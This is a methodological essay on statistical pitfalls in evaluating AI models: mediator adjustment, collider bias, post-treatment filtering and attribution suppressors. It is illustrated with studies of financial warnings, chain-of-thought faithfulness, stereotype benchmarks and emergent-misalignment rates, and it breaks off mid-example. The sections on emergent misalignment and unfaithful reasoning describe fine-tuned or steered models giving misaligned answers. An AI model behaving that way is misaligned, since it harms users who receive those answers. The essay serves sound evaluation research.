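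A consequence of the outcome is also a bad covariate. Suppose a second model rates each response for caution and gives higher ratings to responses that contain warnings. An analyst who compares only responses with equal ratings is in effect comparing responses with similar warnings, and will find that the training changed little. If the rating equals k times the outcome plus random error, with the same variances as before, the adjusted coefficient is again the total effect divided by 1 + k². Length has some of this problem too, because adding a warning makes a response longer.

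Researchers now use language models to extract covariates from notes and conversations, which makes these errors easier to commit. Fujita and Hattori warn that a covariate extracted from text written after the treatment may be a mediator or a proxy for the outcome. They recommend recording when the text was written and deciding what role the covariate can play before using it.

Epidemiologists have had a formal definition of overadjustment bias since 2009, but many still don't say which covariates they consider mediators. *Overadjustment bias in systematic reviews and meta-analyses of socio-economic inequalities in health* covers 84 reviews. Only four clearly defined both confounders and mediators, and only two drew causal diagrams.

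### Setting length instead of adjusting for it

Han's study of financial warnings contains both the error and an experiment that avoids it. Han gave each model 48 fixed prompts, three times each, to measure how often it gave the warnings. Most of the prompts called for recommending or explaining an investment. Eight were requests for plain information, for which the industry rules require no warning. A response could need several warnings, and Han counted each separately, so each model had 456 chances to warn.

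Two automatic detectors searched the responses. The strict one matched the wording of the rules, and the loose one accepted broader phrasing. The strict detector found 27.6 percent of the required warnings in the original model's responses and 6.1 percent in those of the model trained to write plainly. The loose detector found 36.4 and 14.0 percent, so the drop was about 22 points with either detector.

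This drop became an apparent increase when Han added length to the regression. Length is a post-treatment variable, meaning the treatment can change it, and adjusting for it removed too much of the treatment's effect.

Han set length directly by requesting one of four lengths in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message. The set of prompts grew to 192, of which 160 called for at least one warning. This gave each model 608 chances to warn at each length.

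To keep the comparison fair, Han gave the models ample room to finish, and no response hit the limit. Cutting responses off at the target length would have deleted any warning in the last sentence and so created the effect under study. Han also grouped the responses by the length requested rather than the length the model wrote, because the training could still have influenced the written length.

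The table shows how much more or less often the plainly trained model gave a warning than the original, in percentage points, with 95 percent intervals.

| Requested length | Loose detector | Strict detector |
|---|---|---|
| 100 characters | −2.0 (−4.1 to +0.2) | −1.0 (−2.7 to +0.7) |
| 200 characters | +0.7 (−1.6 to +2.9) | −0.3 (−2.3 to +1.6) |
| 400 characters | −5.1 (−7.8 to −2.5) | −3.3 (−5.3 to −1.3) |
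| 800 characters | −5.3 (−8.4 to −2.2) | −4.4 (−7.0 to −2.0) |

The two models hardly differ at the shorter lengths, where both mostly omit the required warnings even though a response of 100 characters has room for one. Han also tested a third model, which was trained further on responses that contained the warnings. Even at 100 characters, it gave them about 60 percentage points more often than the original model.

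An instruction doesn't hold length exactly constant. When Han asked for 800 characters, the original model wrote a median of 1,062 and the third model wrote a median of 620. If the plainly trained model also wrote less than the original at the same target, some of the remaining 3 to 5 points could be due to length.

Han is right not to claim that the training worked through length. The training may have weakened a general tendency to add qualifications, which would have both removed the warnings and shortened the responses. An instruction to be brief could then produce a similar drop in warnings through a different mechanism.

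Han is uncertain which model produced which responses because the software recorded the name of the model it was set to use without checking which one answered. Han had also used the same local connection for the original and the retrained model. The two runs were nine minutes apart, which fits a switch from one model to the other but doesn't prove it, so Han reports all the results on warnings with that reservation. A gap of 22 points makes it unlikely that one model produced both sets of responses, but it doesn't show that the two intended models produced them.

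### Why the sign changed

Blocking the path through length cannot by itself turn a negative effect into a positive one. In the linear equations, adjustment changes the coefficient from c + ab to c. If the training affects warnings only through length, c is zero. If it also makes warnings rarer in other ways, c is negative. Something else must have pushed Han's coefficient above zero, and there are at least three possible causes.

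The training may also have had a direct effect in the opposite direction. If it made warnings 3 points more common at any given length but 25 points less common by shortening responses, the total effect would be −22 and the adjusted coefficient +3. Smit, Boroumand and colleagues (2026) give the general rule in *Not always towards the null*. Adjusting for a mediator moves the estimate toward zero when the indirect effect has the same sign as the rest of the effect. When the signs differ, the estimate moves away from zero or, if the indirect effect is larger, changes sign.

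Smit and colleagues wrote their paper because Schisterman and colleagues had said that the bias from adjusting for a mediator is typically toward zero, and later authors had repeated it. Many researchers therefore considered this adjustment a cautious choice that would at worst understate an effect. Smit and colleagues simulated a population in which education raises the risk of breast cancer overall, even though it also lowers the risk by making women less likely to smoke. The total effect was an increase of 2 percentage points in risk, but adjusting for smoking raised the estimate to 13 points.

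Han's third model appears to be a case of the same kind. It gave far more warnings than the original although its responses were shorter. The difference in length reduced its advantage, so the estimated advantage grew when Han adjusted for length. For the plainly trained model, however, the experiment with set lengths gives little evidence of an opposite direct effect. Only one of the eight differences in the table is positive, and its interval includes zero.

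Length and warnings may also share a hidden cause, such as how risky the investment in the prompt sounds. Adjusting for length can then create a spurious association between the training and the warnings.

Finally, the two models' responses hardly overlapped in length. On the separate set of 637 prompts, about three quarters of the original model's responses hit the 700-token limit, compared with below 1.3 percent for the plainly trained models. A regression can still produce a coefficient "at equal length", but only by extrapolating.

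Suppose the training only shortens responses, and length alone determines how often warnings appear. The rate is 5 percent at 150 characters, 10 percent at 1,000 and 40 percent at 2,000. The original model always writes between 1,000 and 2,000 characters, where the rate rises by 3 percentage points per hundred characters, and the retrained model always writes about 150. The regression's slope therefore comes from the original model's responses. Extending that line to 150 characters predicts a rate of −15.5 percent. The retrained model's actual rate is 5 percent, so the regression estimate of the training's effect is an increase of 20.5 points.

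Han's regression used the logarithm of length and log-odds, so it could not predict a negative rate. But it still had to assume the curve's shape at lengths where one of the models had written very little. The published results don't show whether extrapolation or a hidden common cause was responsible, but either would have affected the regression without affecting the comparison by requested length.

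### Effects that shrink but do not vanish

Adjustment often removes only part of an effect, and researchers may then treat the remainder as the real part. This issue arises in PRISM-X (Kirk et al.), which found that people preferred the two models trained on human ratings. One was trained on everyone's pooled ratings, and the other also learned a short numerical profile of each user. Participants compared both with the unmodified model, Llama 3.1 8B, and with a model that received a written description of the user in its prompt.

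In each trial, a participant wrote one opening message and saw a response from each model. Opening responses averaged 306 characters from the unmodified model, 355 from the two trained models and 262 from the model with the written description. Each additional 100 characters was associated with 1.57 times the odds of being chosen.

The table compares each model with the unmodified one, before and after adjustment for length. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference.

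| | Odds of being chosen after the opening response | Odds of being ranked best after the conversation | Rating from 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on pooled ratings | 1.31 → 1.02 | 1.60 → 1.19 | +4.33 → +2.54 |
| Trained with user profiles | 1.46 → 1.14 | 1.70 → 1.19 | +5.78 → +3.26 |
| Written description in the prompt | 0.80 → 0.98 | 0.80 → 1.00 | −3.61 → −1.96 |

The product of the two slopes roughly predicts the changes in the opening choice. Each extra hundred characters multiplies the odds by 1.57, so an extra 49 characters multiplies them by about 1.25. Dividing 1.31 by 1.25 gives 1.05, close to the adjusted figure of 1.02.

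Smit and colleagues note that adding any good predictor of the outcome to a regression can change an odds ratio, even if the treatment doesn't affect that predictor. The ratings don't have this problem, and the adjustment removed between 41 and 46 percent of each difference in ratings.

The researchers decided which model produced each response, and length came afterwards, so length cannot be a confounder here. The unadjusted figures show how much people preferred the trained models as they were. Adjusting for length removes part of that preference, and what that part means depends on why people liked longer responses. If they were rewarding padding, a developer might want to discount it. But a second AI model that scored the conversations also found the trained models more specific, and specific answers take more characters. If people liked the longer responses for being more specific, adjusting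 for length removes some of the benefit of being specific.

The model with user profiles keeps an advantage after adjustment, which Kirk and colleagues take as a sign that personalisation does more than lengthen responses. Its advantage over the unmodified model is weak evidence for this, because it also benefited generally from training on human ratings. The model trained on pooled ratings is a better comparison. After adjustment, it and the model with user profiles have the same odds ratio for being ranked best, 1.19, and their ratings differ by less than one point.

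Total length is an even worse covariate for judgments made after a whole conversation. People may talk longer with a model they like, in which case length is partly a result of the preference. Kirk and colleagues recognized this and studied how length affects choice using the opening response, whose length was set before the participant had reacted to anything.

Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, explicitly call length a mediator. They took real requests in which a user had given a model a role, such as "as a data scientist", and made a second version of each without the role. They gave both versions to eight models and had another model score the responses from 1 to 5 using a checklist. A program checked whether the responses obeyed explicit constraints, such as a word count or a ban on commas.

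Assigning a role made responses longer, especially in the four models of the Qwen family. Ji and colleagues dealt with this in two ways. They kept only pairs in which the response with the role was between 0.8 and 1.2 times as long as the one without it. Separately, they used all pairs and regressed the difference in score on the difference in log length. These are the results for the Qwen models:

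| Effect of the role on | All pairs | Pairs of similar length | Regression adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth of expertise | +0.965 | +0.459 | +0.357 |
| Completeness of the work requested | +0.687 | +0.225 | +0.205 |
| Correctness within the field | +0.373 | +0.305 | +0.126 |
| Consistency across turns | +0.333 | +0.329 | +0.121 |
| Avoiding unsupported specifics | −0.06 | +0.05 | −0.009 |

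The last row covers details, such as statistics, citations and named institutions, that nothing in the conversation supports. The score got slightly worse with a role, and the difference disappeared after adjustment. Ji and colleagues conclude that a role makes a model elaborate, and that elaboration creates more opportunities for unsupported claims. Many researchers would have concluded that roles do not make models fabricate, but someone who assigns the role receives those claims whether or not they come from elaboration.

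That reading gets the causal order right, but the evidence for it is weak. The original difference was only 0.06 on a five-point scale, so there was little effect for length to explain, and for some models the difference was not statistically significant. Human raters also agreed only moderately with the automatic scores on this measure.

Matching left nearly the whole effect on consistency across turns, while regression left about a third of it. The two methods use different data. Matching keeps only the requests on which the role happened not to change length much, and the role itself helped determine which requests those were, so the matched figure is an average over an unusual group. Regression uses all the requests but assumes that the score changes linearly with log length.

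Models followed explicit constraints less often when given a role, and longer responses explain almost none of the decline. Strict accuracy fell by 17 to 30 points in every model. Across about 33,000 checks, the odds ratio for satisfying a constraint was 0.124 before adjusting for length and 0.127 after. In one case, extra text did cause the failure. When asked for a search pattern without commas, a model with no role gave only the pattern, but the same model in the role of an analyst added an explanation that contained four commas.

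### What remains apart from length

The total effect doesn't show what a treatment does apart from its effect on length, and there are good reasons to want to know. A company that plans to limit every response to 400 characters needs to know how two models differ at that length. Someone comparing writing styles may want to know whether people prefer one style when neither response is wordier.

Benchmark designers have a similar interest, because graders often favor long answers and a developer could raise a model's score by making it verbose. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) includes a length-adjusted score for its open-ended tasks. The researchers ran models under several verbosity conditions and measured how much the score rose with length. They then lowered the scores of responses longer than a reference length and raised those of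 shorter ones. Responses with a safety-critical error still score zero, even if they are short.

Estimating the slope from verbosity conditions is sensible. Among ordinary responses, the longer ones may score well because they reflect more knowledge of the case, and a penalty based on that relationship would lower scores for that knowledge. Varying the verbosity comes closer to measuring how much wordiness alone raises the score. The adjusted score still doesn't measure how useful a response is to a doctor, who may need the details that made it long.

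A study's estimand is the quantity it sets out to estimate. Fujita and Hattori write that mediator adjustment "targets a different estimand", and they recommend deciding on the estimand before choosing covariates. Smit and colleagues point out that overadjustment bias exists only relative to a particular estimand. In the worked example, −1 is a correct estimate of what the training would do to warnings if both copies wrote equally long responses, but it is badly wrong as an estimate of what the training actually did to them.

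A regression can estimate the effect of training apart from length only if the groups' lengths overlap and no hidden common cause of length and the outcome biases the result. The effect may also vary with length. In Han's experiment, a gap was detectable only at the two longer requested lengths, so no single number describes the effect.

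## Colliders and how filtering distorts an effect

Adjusting for response length can distort an effect even when length has no influence on the outcome. Suppose training on formal text makes a model write longer responses, and prompts about risky investments do too. Risky prompts also lead to more warnings, regardless of response length. Length is then a collider, meaning that both the training and the riskiness of the prompt affect it.

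Among responses of equal length, knowing one cause of length helps predict the other. If a model trained on formal text wrote only 500 characters, the prompt was probably about a safe investment. If a model trained on informal text wrote 500 characters, the prompt was more likely about a risky one. A comparison at 500 characters therefore tends to compare the first model's responses to safe prompts with the second model's responses to risky prompts, which makes formal text appear to produce fewer warnings than it does. Conditioning on a consequence of length, such as the time a user spends reading, causes a weaker version of the same problem.

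### The birth-weight paradox

Epidemiologists encountered this in data on smoking and newborn deaths. *Methodological Challenges in International Comparisons of Perinatal Mortality* recounts a finding by Yerushalmy. Babies whose mothers smoked were more likely to die in their first weeks than those whose mothers did not, both overall and among babies above roughly 3,000 grams. Among babies with a low birth weight, however, those whose mothers smoked were less likely to die, which at face value would mean that smoking protects small babies.

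Hernández-Díaz, Schisterman and Hernán offered another explanation in 2006, with a causal graph in which birth weight is a collider. Smoking lowers birth weight, and so do rarer and more dangerous problems such as birth defects. Smoking is often the reason a smoker's baby is small, whereas a non-smoker's baby must be small for some other reason, often a more dangerous one.

Invented figures for 10,000 babies in each group show how this can reverse a comparison. Smoking doubles the risk of death for babies without a defect, from 1 to 2 percent. A defect raises the risk to 30 percent whether or not the mother smoked. All babies with a defect are small, but weight itself has no effect on survival.

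| | Mother did not smoke | Mother smoked |
|---|---|---|
| Low weight, with a defect | 100 babies, 30 deaths | 100 babies, 30 deaths |
| Low weight, no defect | 400 babies, 4 deaths | 900 babies, 18 deaths |
| Normal weight | 9,500 babies, 95 deaths | 9,000 babies, 180 deaths |
| Death rate at low weight | 6.8% | 4.8% |
| Death rate at normal weight | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| Death rate overall | 1.29% | 2.28% |

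Smoking doesn't help any baby in this example. The low-weight babies of smokers die less often because a tenth of them have a defect, compared with a fifth of the low-weight babies of non-smokers. Adjusting for every common cause of smoking and infant death would not fix this comparison. *The formal approach to quantitative causal inference in epidemiology* points out that it has no causal interpretation as long as birth weight and death have unmeasured common causes.

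The collider explanation shows that a harmful exposure can look protective, but not that hidden causes are strong enough to explain the whole reversal in the real data. Researchers have found the same crossover when comparing twins with single babies, and older mothers with younger ones. A rival explanation, the fetuses-at-risk approach, divides deaths by the number of fetuses still in the womb at a given stage of pregnancy, instead of the number of babies born at that stage. *Does Adjusting for Causal Intermediate Confounders Resolve the Perinatal Crossover Paradox?* describes a similar puzzle for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that appears to protect babies once an analysis separates out its effect through early birth.

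Collider bias can also be too small to matter. *The Obesity Paradox in Cancer* reviews studies in which obese cancer patients seem to do better than others. Obesity and smoking both cause cancer, so patients who are not obese are more likely to be smokers, which could make obesity look protective. But the review cites Sperrin and colleagues, who calculated that this bias is too small to explain the large differences in the data. Banack, Mayeda and colleagues (2024) warn in *Collider stratification bias II* that when the bias is large, the estimate reflects no causal relationship in any population, including the one that produced the data.

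### When the covariate does nothing to the outcome

The size of the bias is easy to work out if the relationships are linear. Let X be the formality of the training text, which a researcher assigns at random, and let U be the riskiness of the prompt, which nobody has measured. M is response length, Y is the number of warnings, and e is leftover variation in length. X, U and e are independent, each with variance 1, and

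M = X + U + e

Y = X + U

The effect of X on Y is 1, and a regression of Y on X alone recovers it. Adjusting for length can distort this estimate, even though length does not appear in the equation for Y.

We can find the adjusted coefficient by removing from length (M) and warnings (Y) the parts that X predicts, which leaves U + e for length and U for warnings. Their covariance is 1 and the variance of U + e is 2, so length gets a slope of 0.5 even though it has no effect on warnings. Length rises by 1 for each unit of X, so the coefficient of X falls by 0.5, from 1 to 0.5.

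The regression subtracts the same 0.5 whatever the true effect is:

| Equation for the outcome | True effect of X | Coefficient of X after adjusting for M |
|---|---|---|
| Y = X + U | 1 | 0.5 |
| Y = 0.5X + U | 0.5 | 0 |
| Y = 0.25X + U | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| Y = U | 0 | −0.5 |

In the second row, a real effect vanishes even though the covariate is neither a confounder nor a mediator. In the last row, there is no real effect, but the estimate shows one.

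Smaller influences produce a much smaller bias. If X and U each changed length by 0.3 instead of 1, and U changed warnings by 0.3, the regression would subtract only about 0.025. For the general equations used earlier for mediators, in which training changes length by a and the leftover terms are e₁ and e₂, the adjusted coefficient is

c − a × Cov(e₁, e₂) / Var(e₁)

It equals the direct effect c only if the leftover variation in length is unrelated to the leftover variation in warnings, or if the training does not change length.

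If length does affect warnings, it is a mediator on the path training → length → warnings and a collider on the path training → length ← prompt riskiness → warnings. Adjusting for length closes the first path and opens the second, so the estimate omits the indirect effect through length and includes collider bias.

This is mediator-outcome confounding, and random assignment of the treatment does not prevent it, because U still affects both length and warnings. Measuring U and adjusting for it too solves the problem, and in the example this brings the coefficient of X back to 1. Researchers can also set length themselves, as Han did with the financial warnings. Methods that divide an effect into natural direct and indirect parts must assume that no such hidden causes remain.

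### Filtering after the treatment

Dropping cases has the same effect as adjusting if the treatment influences which cases remain. In *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres give the example of a civics class that a school assigns at random. The class makes students more interested in politics but doesn't affect whether they vote. Students from richer families are more interested in politics and more likely to vote. Suppose a researcher looks only at students whose interest is still low after the class. Those who took the class stayed uninterested despite it, so they are more likely to come from the poorest families than those who didn't take it. The class will therefore appear to discourage voting, as in the last row of the table above.

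Montgomery and colleagues also ran an online experiment with about 1,200 people. Everyone read a short biography of Allison Eid, a judge on the Colorado Supreme Court. A randomly chosen group also read that Donald Trump had named her as a possible pick for the US Supreme Court. Participants then rated how likely they were to vote to keep her in office on a four-point scale, and placed her on a seven-point scale from liberal to conservative.

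| Analysis | Effect of the endorsement on support |
|---|---|
| All participants | −0.214 |
| Adjusted for ideological distance from Eid | −0.057 |
| Only participants who felt close to Eid | +0.257 |
| Only participants who felt far from Eid | −0.460 |

The first figure is the effect of the endorsement. The second is statistically indistinguishable from zero, but this doesn't show that the endorsement mattered only because it made Eid seem more distant. Participants judged Eid's ideology after reading the biography, and the endorsement raised Eid's average placement from 3.8 to 4.8. As a result, people who felt close to Eid without the endorsement were mostly moderates, averaging 3.65 on the same scale, while those who felt close to Eid with it were more conservative, averaging 4.63. The positive effect in the third row comes from comparing these two groups.

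The mistake is common even among researchers who run experiments. Montgomery and colleagues reviewed 75 experimental articles from three leading political science journals and found that 35 conditioned on a variable that the treatment could have changed. Nine of those 35 articles themselves showed that the treatment had changed it.

People who evaluate language models filter just as freely, dropping refusals, responses that a program cannot parse, wrong answers and incoherent text. These filters depend on what the model wrote, which training may have changed, so they can distort the measured effect of training. Filtering prompts is harmless if the filter depends only on features fixed before training.

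### Correct answers and faithful reasoning

A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes out before giving an answer. Researchers call it faithful if it reflects how the model reached the answer. One way to test this is to change a step and see whether the answer changes accordingly. Some studies run this test only on problems the model originally solved. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (Pan and Pan, 2026) measured how this filter affects the faithfulness score.

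They gave models arithmetic problems in which each step depends on earlier ones. They then changed one intermediate value, presented the altered problem separately and had a program compute the new correct answer. Let C be 1 if the model solved the original problem and 0 otherwise, and let A be 1 if its answer to the altered problem matched the new correct answer. The score over all problems is the average of A. The filtered score is the average of A among problems where C is 1, which equals E[AC]/E[C]. Subtracting one from the other gives

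gap = E[AC]/E[C] − E[A] = Cov(A, C) / P(C = 1)

This follows from algebra, without causal assumptions. The gap is zero if A and C are uncorrelated, or if the model solves every original problem so that the filter removes nothing.

GLM-5.3 solved 515 of 1,000 original problems, and its answer changed correctly on 299 of those, or 58.1 percent. Across all 1,000 problems, its answer changed correctly on 507, or 50.7 percent. Filtering to the solved problems therefore raised the score by 7.4 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from 4.3 to 10.4. Three other models had gaps of 1.6, 2.4 and 6.0 points, and the intervals for the two smallest gaps included zero.

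Difficulty is a plausible reason. A model is less likely to solve either version of a hard problem, so keeping only problems with correct answers favors easier ones. Pan and Pan used the number of steps they could have altered as a rough measure of difficulty. On problems with one such step, GLM-5.3 solved 75 percent of the originals and its answer changed correctly 92 percent of the time. With eight steps, the figures were 36 and 42 percent. Differences between problems with different numbers of steps accounted for 42.8 percent of the gap. But problems with eleven steps had a higher rate of correct changes than those with eight, so the count is an imperfect measure of difficulty. When Pan and Pan instead grouped the same results by how far the alteration moved the correct answer, differences between groups accounted for only 26.6 percent of the gap.

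The filter could also create collider bias. A model may get the right answer by following its written reasoning or by taking a shortcut, such as copying a number planted in the problem, so correctness is a collider, a common effect of both. Among correct answers, a model that did not follow its reasoning usually took a shortcut, even if following reasoning and taking shortcuts are unrelated across all answers. Pan and Pan derive formulas for this bias, but they do not demonstrate it in their main runs. Their detector found no shortcut use in those runs, although it could have missed a model that silently copied a correct number.

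In a separate probe, they told models to rely on a stated value that was wrong. Deepseek-v4-pro used it in all 12 usable tests and so answered all 12 incorrectly. Keeping only correct answers would have discarded all 12 cases, which are exactly the ones a study of unfaithful reasoning should keep.

Pan and Pan also simulated two models for which the filter reverses the ranking. The first follows its reasoning 45 percent of the time and the second 70 percent, but among correct answers the first does so 50 percent of the time and the second 31 percent. The simulation assumes that reasoning without a shortcut leads to the right answer only once in a thousand attempts. When they raised this to one in ten, reversals almost disappeared, so such a reversal is possible but unlikely. Their real results show a milder reordering. Among the four models that made errors, deepseek-v4-pro scores highest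 over all problems and third highest after filtering, though the differences are small enough to be due to chance.

The 7.4 points are good evidence that the filter changes the score, but weaker evidence about faithfulness. The altered problem can be solved on its own, so A records whether the model solved it. A model that solves one version of a problem will tend to solve a close variant, however its reasoning relates to its answer. Pan and Pan recommend scoring every case when possible, which removes the filter's effect but leaves this ambiguity.

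### Stereotypes among answered questions

Han's ambiguous questions about Korean social groups come from the KoBBQ benchmark. Each question offers an answer that fits a stereotype, one that goes against it, and "unknown". A common measure of bias leaves out the "unknown" replies and takes the share of the remaining answers that fit the stereotype.

Han gave one of the style-trained checkpoints further safety training. By the usual measure, this made the model more biased:

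| | Before safety training | After safety training |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that fit the stereotype | 1,397 | 535 |
| Answers that go against it | 223 | 40 |
| Stereotyped share of answers | 86.2% | 93.0% |
| Stereotyped answers as a share of all scorable responses | 17.2% | 6.7% |

A user would see far fewer stereotyped answers after the safety training. The model switched from a stereotyped answer to "unknown" on 827 questions and the other way on only 11. Among answers other than "unknown", the stereotyped share rose because answers against the stereotype fell by an even larger proportion.

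The two shares also describe different questions. The model answered 1,631 distinct questions before or after safety training, but only 564 of them both times. On those 564, Han's counts imply that the stereotyped share was 93.4 percent before the training and 92.9 percent after it. The whole increase therefore came from the change in which questions the model answered.

Han concludes that when training affects which questions the model answers, a difference in this share does not show that the model's preference for stereotypes changed. The small change on the 564 shared questions doesn't prove that the preference stayed the same either, because the model answered those questions despite the safety training and may have a different preference on the others. The stereotyped share of all responses avoids the filter and is also the figure that matters to users.

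### Coherence and misaligned answers

Studies of emergent misalignment usually score each response for coherence as well as alignment, so that gibberish does not count as misaligned. Rao and colleagues used a scoring prompt in which 0 means text that is not valid English and 50 means a somewhat confused, rambling answer. A false or nasty answer can still score 100 for coherence if it is clear.

Researchers apply the threshold in two ways that are easy to confuse. They may count a response as misaligned only if it is also coherent, then divide the number of misaligned responses by the total. This makes the outcome stricter but keeps every response in the comparison. Or they may discard the incoherent responses first and divide by the number that remain, which conditions on coherence, a variable the training can change.

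Suppose two models each give 100 answers:

| | Coherent | Coherent and misaligned | Share of coherent answers | Share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 18 | 20% | 18% |
| Model B | 40 | 12 | 30% | 12% |

Model B is worse among coherent answers, but model A is worse among all answers, so a user will receive coherent harmful answers more often from A. Neither column is enough to show which model is more inclined to harm, because nobody knows what B's 60 incoherent answers would have been if the model had stayed coherent. B's rate could be anywhere from 12 percent, if all of them had been harmless, to 72 percent, if all had been harmful. A's range is only 18 to 28 percent. B's 40 coherent answers may also come mostly from the prompts that are best at eliciting harmful ones.

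Published studies use different denominators for misalignment rates. *Position* (2026), which calls for stronger evidence in misalignment research, divides by the number of coherent responses. Its researchers fine-tuned models on two datasets of harmless but unusual preferences, one about aesthetics and one scatological, and collected 1,200 responses from each. After the aesthetic training, 54 of 918 coherent responses were misaligned, or 5.9 percent. After the scatological training, 47 of 1,039 were, or 4.5 percent. As shares of all responses, the rates are 4.5 and 3.9 percent, so more than half of the difference between the datasets disappears. The choice of denominator does not affect the main claim, that harmless data can also lead to misaligned responses, but it does affect comparisons with rates from other papers, such as the one *Position* makes with a rate of 4.01 percent for a model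 trained on misaligned code.

*Conditional misalignment* (2026), a study of models that misbehave only in certain contexts, also removes incoherent responses before calculating the misalignment rate. In one variant it raises the coherence threshold from 50 to 99. It leaves out refusals too, and in some experiments, responses that consist of code or recipes. Excluding code and recipes is reasonable, since a recipe given in answer to a general question is not a sign of good or bad values. But training can change how often a model refuses or writes code. If safety training turned harmless answers into refusals and left the harmful ones unchanged, the misalignment rate would go up.

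The definition in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) is alignment below 30 and coherence above 50. This is compatible with either denominator, so a reader also needs to know the number of responses.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) varies both thresholds and checks whether the models stay in the same order. This usefully tests whether the order depends on the specific choices of 50 and 30. It does not test the choice of denominator, because each coherence threshold still determines which responses receive an alignment score.

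Nadaf reports misalignment rates over all responses and also records them over coherent responses alone. One experiment steered an ordinary model along a direction associated with reckless personas. At the strongest setting within the planned range, 98.1 percent of responses were coherent, and 45.4 percent of all responses were both coherent and misaligned. One step stronger, only 4.7 percent were coherent, and the rate over all responses fell to a reported 5.4 percent, which cannot be exactly right because it exceeds the share of coherent responses. But 87.4 percent of the few coherent responses were misaligned, so the drop in the overall rate does not show that stronger steering made the model safer.

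That second figure has its own problem, since it describes only the few responses that stayed coherent under steering that made the rest incoherent. In short, the stronger setting broke the model. Nadaf decided before the run to base the main test on the weaker settings.

The denominator made no difference for Nadaf's fine-tuned models in the main causal experiments, because all their responses were coherent. Readers can check whether the denominator matters when a paper reports the share of coherent responses next to each misalignment rate.

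### Suppressors in feature attribution

Colliders also affect explanations of what a predictive model relies on. Feature attribution scores the importance of each of a model's inputs, or features. A popular version, the Shapley value, averages the change in the prediction from adding a feature to each possible set of the other features. Martin and Haufe (2026) show in *cc-Shapley* that these scores can make a harmless feature look protective and a harmful one look beneficial.

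In their simplest example, a doctor tests a patient's blood glucose to diagnose diabetes, but the patient has eaten breakfast. Let Y be 1 if the patient has diabetes, which is true of 15 percent of patients, and let C be the grams of carbohydrate in the breakfast. The glucose reading is

G = 85 + 0.4C + 40Y + noise

where the noise has a standard deviation of 10. Diabetes and breakfast are unrelated, but both raise the reading, so the reading is a collider.

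For a given reading, the more carbohydrate the patient ate at breakfast, the less likely diabetes is. Suppose the reading is 129. If the patient ate 60 grams, the reading is equally far from what the equation predicts with and without diabetes, and the probability of diabetes stays at 15 percent. If the patient ate 110 grams, breakfast explains the whole reading and the probability falls below 0.1 percent. If the patient ate only 10 grams, the probability rises above 99 percent.

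With two features, the Shapley value of breakfast is

½ (E[Y | C] − E[Y]) + ½ (E[Y | C, G] − E[Y | G])

The first part is zero, because breakfast alone carries no information about diabetes. The second part conditions on the reading and is negative when breakfast was large. Someone looking at the scores could conclude that a big breakfast protects against diabetes.

Breakfast is a suppressor here, a variable that improves a prediction by removing irrelevant variation from another variable. Martin and Haufe use the term for any feature connected to the outcome through a path with a collider. It makes sense to include such a feature in a model, since a doctor who knows what the patient ate can interpret the reading better. But it is a mistake to treat breakfast's score as evidence about the causes of diabetes.

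The proposed remedy, cc-Shapley, sets the other features to chosen values instead of observing them. Setting the glucose reading removes the causal arrows into it, so the reading no longer connects breakfast with diabetes, and breakfast gets a score of zero. When the method scores the reading, it still accounts for breakfast, and the reading gets credit for the more precise diagnosis.

In a second simulated example, a high body mass index raises the risk of diabetes, but with ordinary Shapley values it appears to lower the risk. The model also uses two measures of blood sugar, which both diabetes and body mass index affect. With cc-Shapley, a high body mass index appears to raise the risk. Martin and Haufe found less dramatic changes in real data on proteins in cells. The ordinary Shapley values of two proteins departed from the proteins' simple association with the target, and the cc-Shapley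 values stayed closer to it.

Their method needs a causal graph. It also requires fitting two predictive models for every combination of a feature and a set of other features, which quickly becomes impractical as the number of features grows. Each variable in the graph must also mean the same thing in every case, which is not true of a pixel in a photograph.

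## Splitting an effect into direct and indirect parts

In the linear equations for mediators, the total effect of training is c + ab, where c is the direct part and ab is the part that passes through length. The split is this simple only because an extra hundred characters adds the same number of warnings whichever copy of the model writes them. If training also changes how many warnings those extra characters add, c and ab no longer have single values. Robins and Greenland (1992) and Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001) gave definitions that work for any relationship between the variables.

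### The definitions

X is 1 for a treated case and 0 for an untreated one. M(x) is the value the mediator would take if someone set the treatment to x. Y(x, m) is the outcome that would result if someone set the treatment to x and the mediator to m. Nesting the two gives Y(1, M(0)), the outcome for a treated case whose mediator keeps the value it would have had without treatment. E stands for the average over all cases.

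| Effect | Definition |
|---|---|
| Total effect | E[Y(1, M(1))] − E[Y(0, M(0))] |
| Controlled direct effect at m | E[Y(1, m)] − E[Y(0, m)] |
| Natural direct effect | E[Y(1, M(0))] − E[Y(0, M(0))] |
| Natural indirect effect | E[Y(0, M(1))] − E[Y(0, M(0))] |
| Total indirect effect | E[Y(1, M(1))] − E[Y(1, M(0))] |

The natural direct effect and the total indirect effect always add up to the total effect, because E[Y(1, M(0))] appears in both with opposite signs. The natural direct and natural indirect effects generally don't add up to the total effect, because neither includes what happens when the treatment and the changed mediator occur together. The missing amount is the mediated interaction, which equals the total indirect effect minus the natural indirect effect.

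Papers use "natural indirect effect" for two different quantities, so readers have to check which one is meant. *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects* (Miles, 2022) traces the names. Robins and Greenland wrote of a "pure direct effect" and a "total indirect effect". Pearl renamed the pure direct effect the "natural direct effect", but defined the "natural indirect effect" with the treatment at baseline, which makes it different from the total indirect effect. Many later authors, including Miles, use "natural indirect effect" to mean the total indirect effect. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) also does this, and points out that the baseline version and the natural direct effect would not add up to the total effect. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) states that Pearl kept both of Robins and Greenland's definitions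 and changed only the names, but this is true only of the direct effect.

### A worked example

Suppose training on formal text makes a model write long responses more often, and the outcome is whether a response contains a warning.

| | Warnings in short responses | Warnings in long responses | Share of responses that are long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.10 | 0.20 | 20% |
| Trained on formal text | 0.20 | 0.60 | 70% |

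Assume for now that these are also the rates we would see if we set the length ourselves. The definitions then need four averages:

- E[Y(0, M(0))] = 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.12
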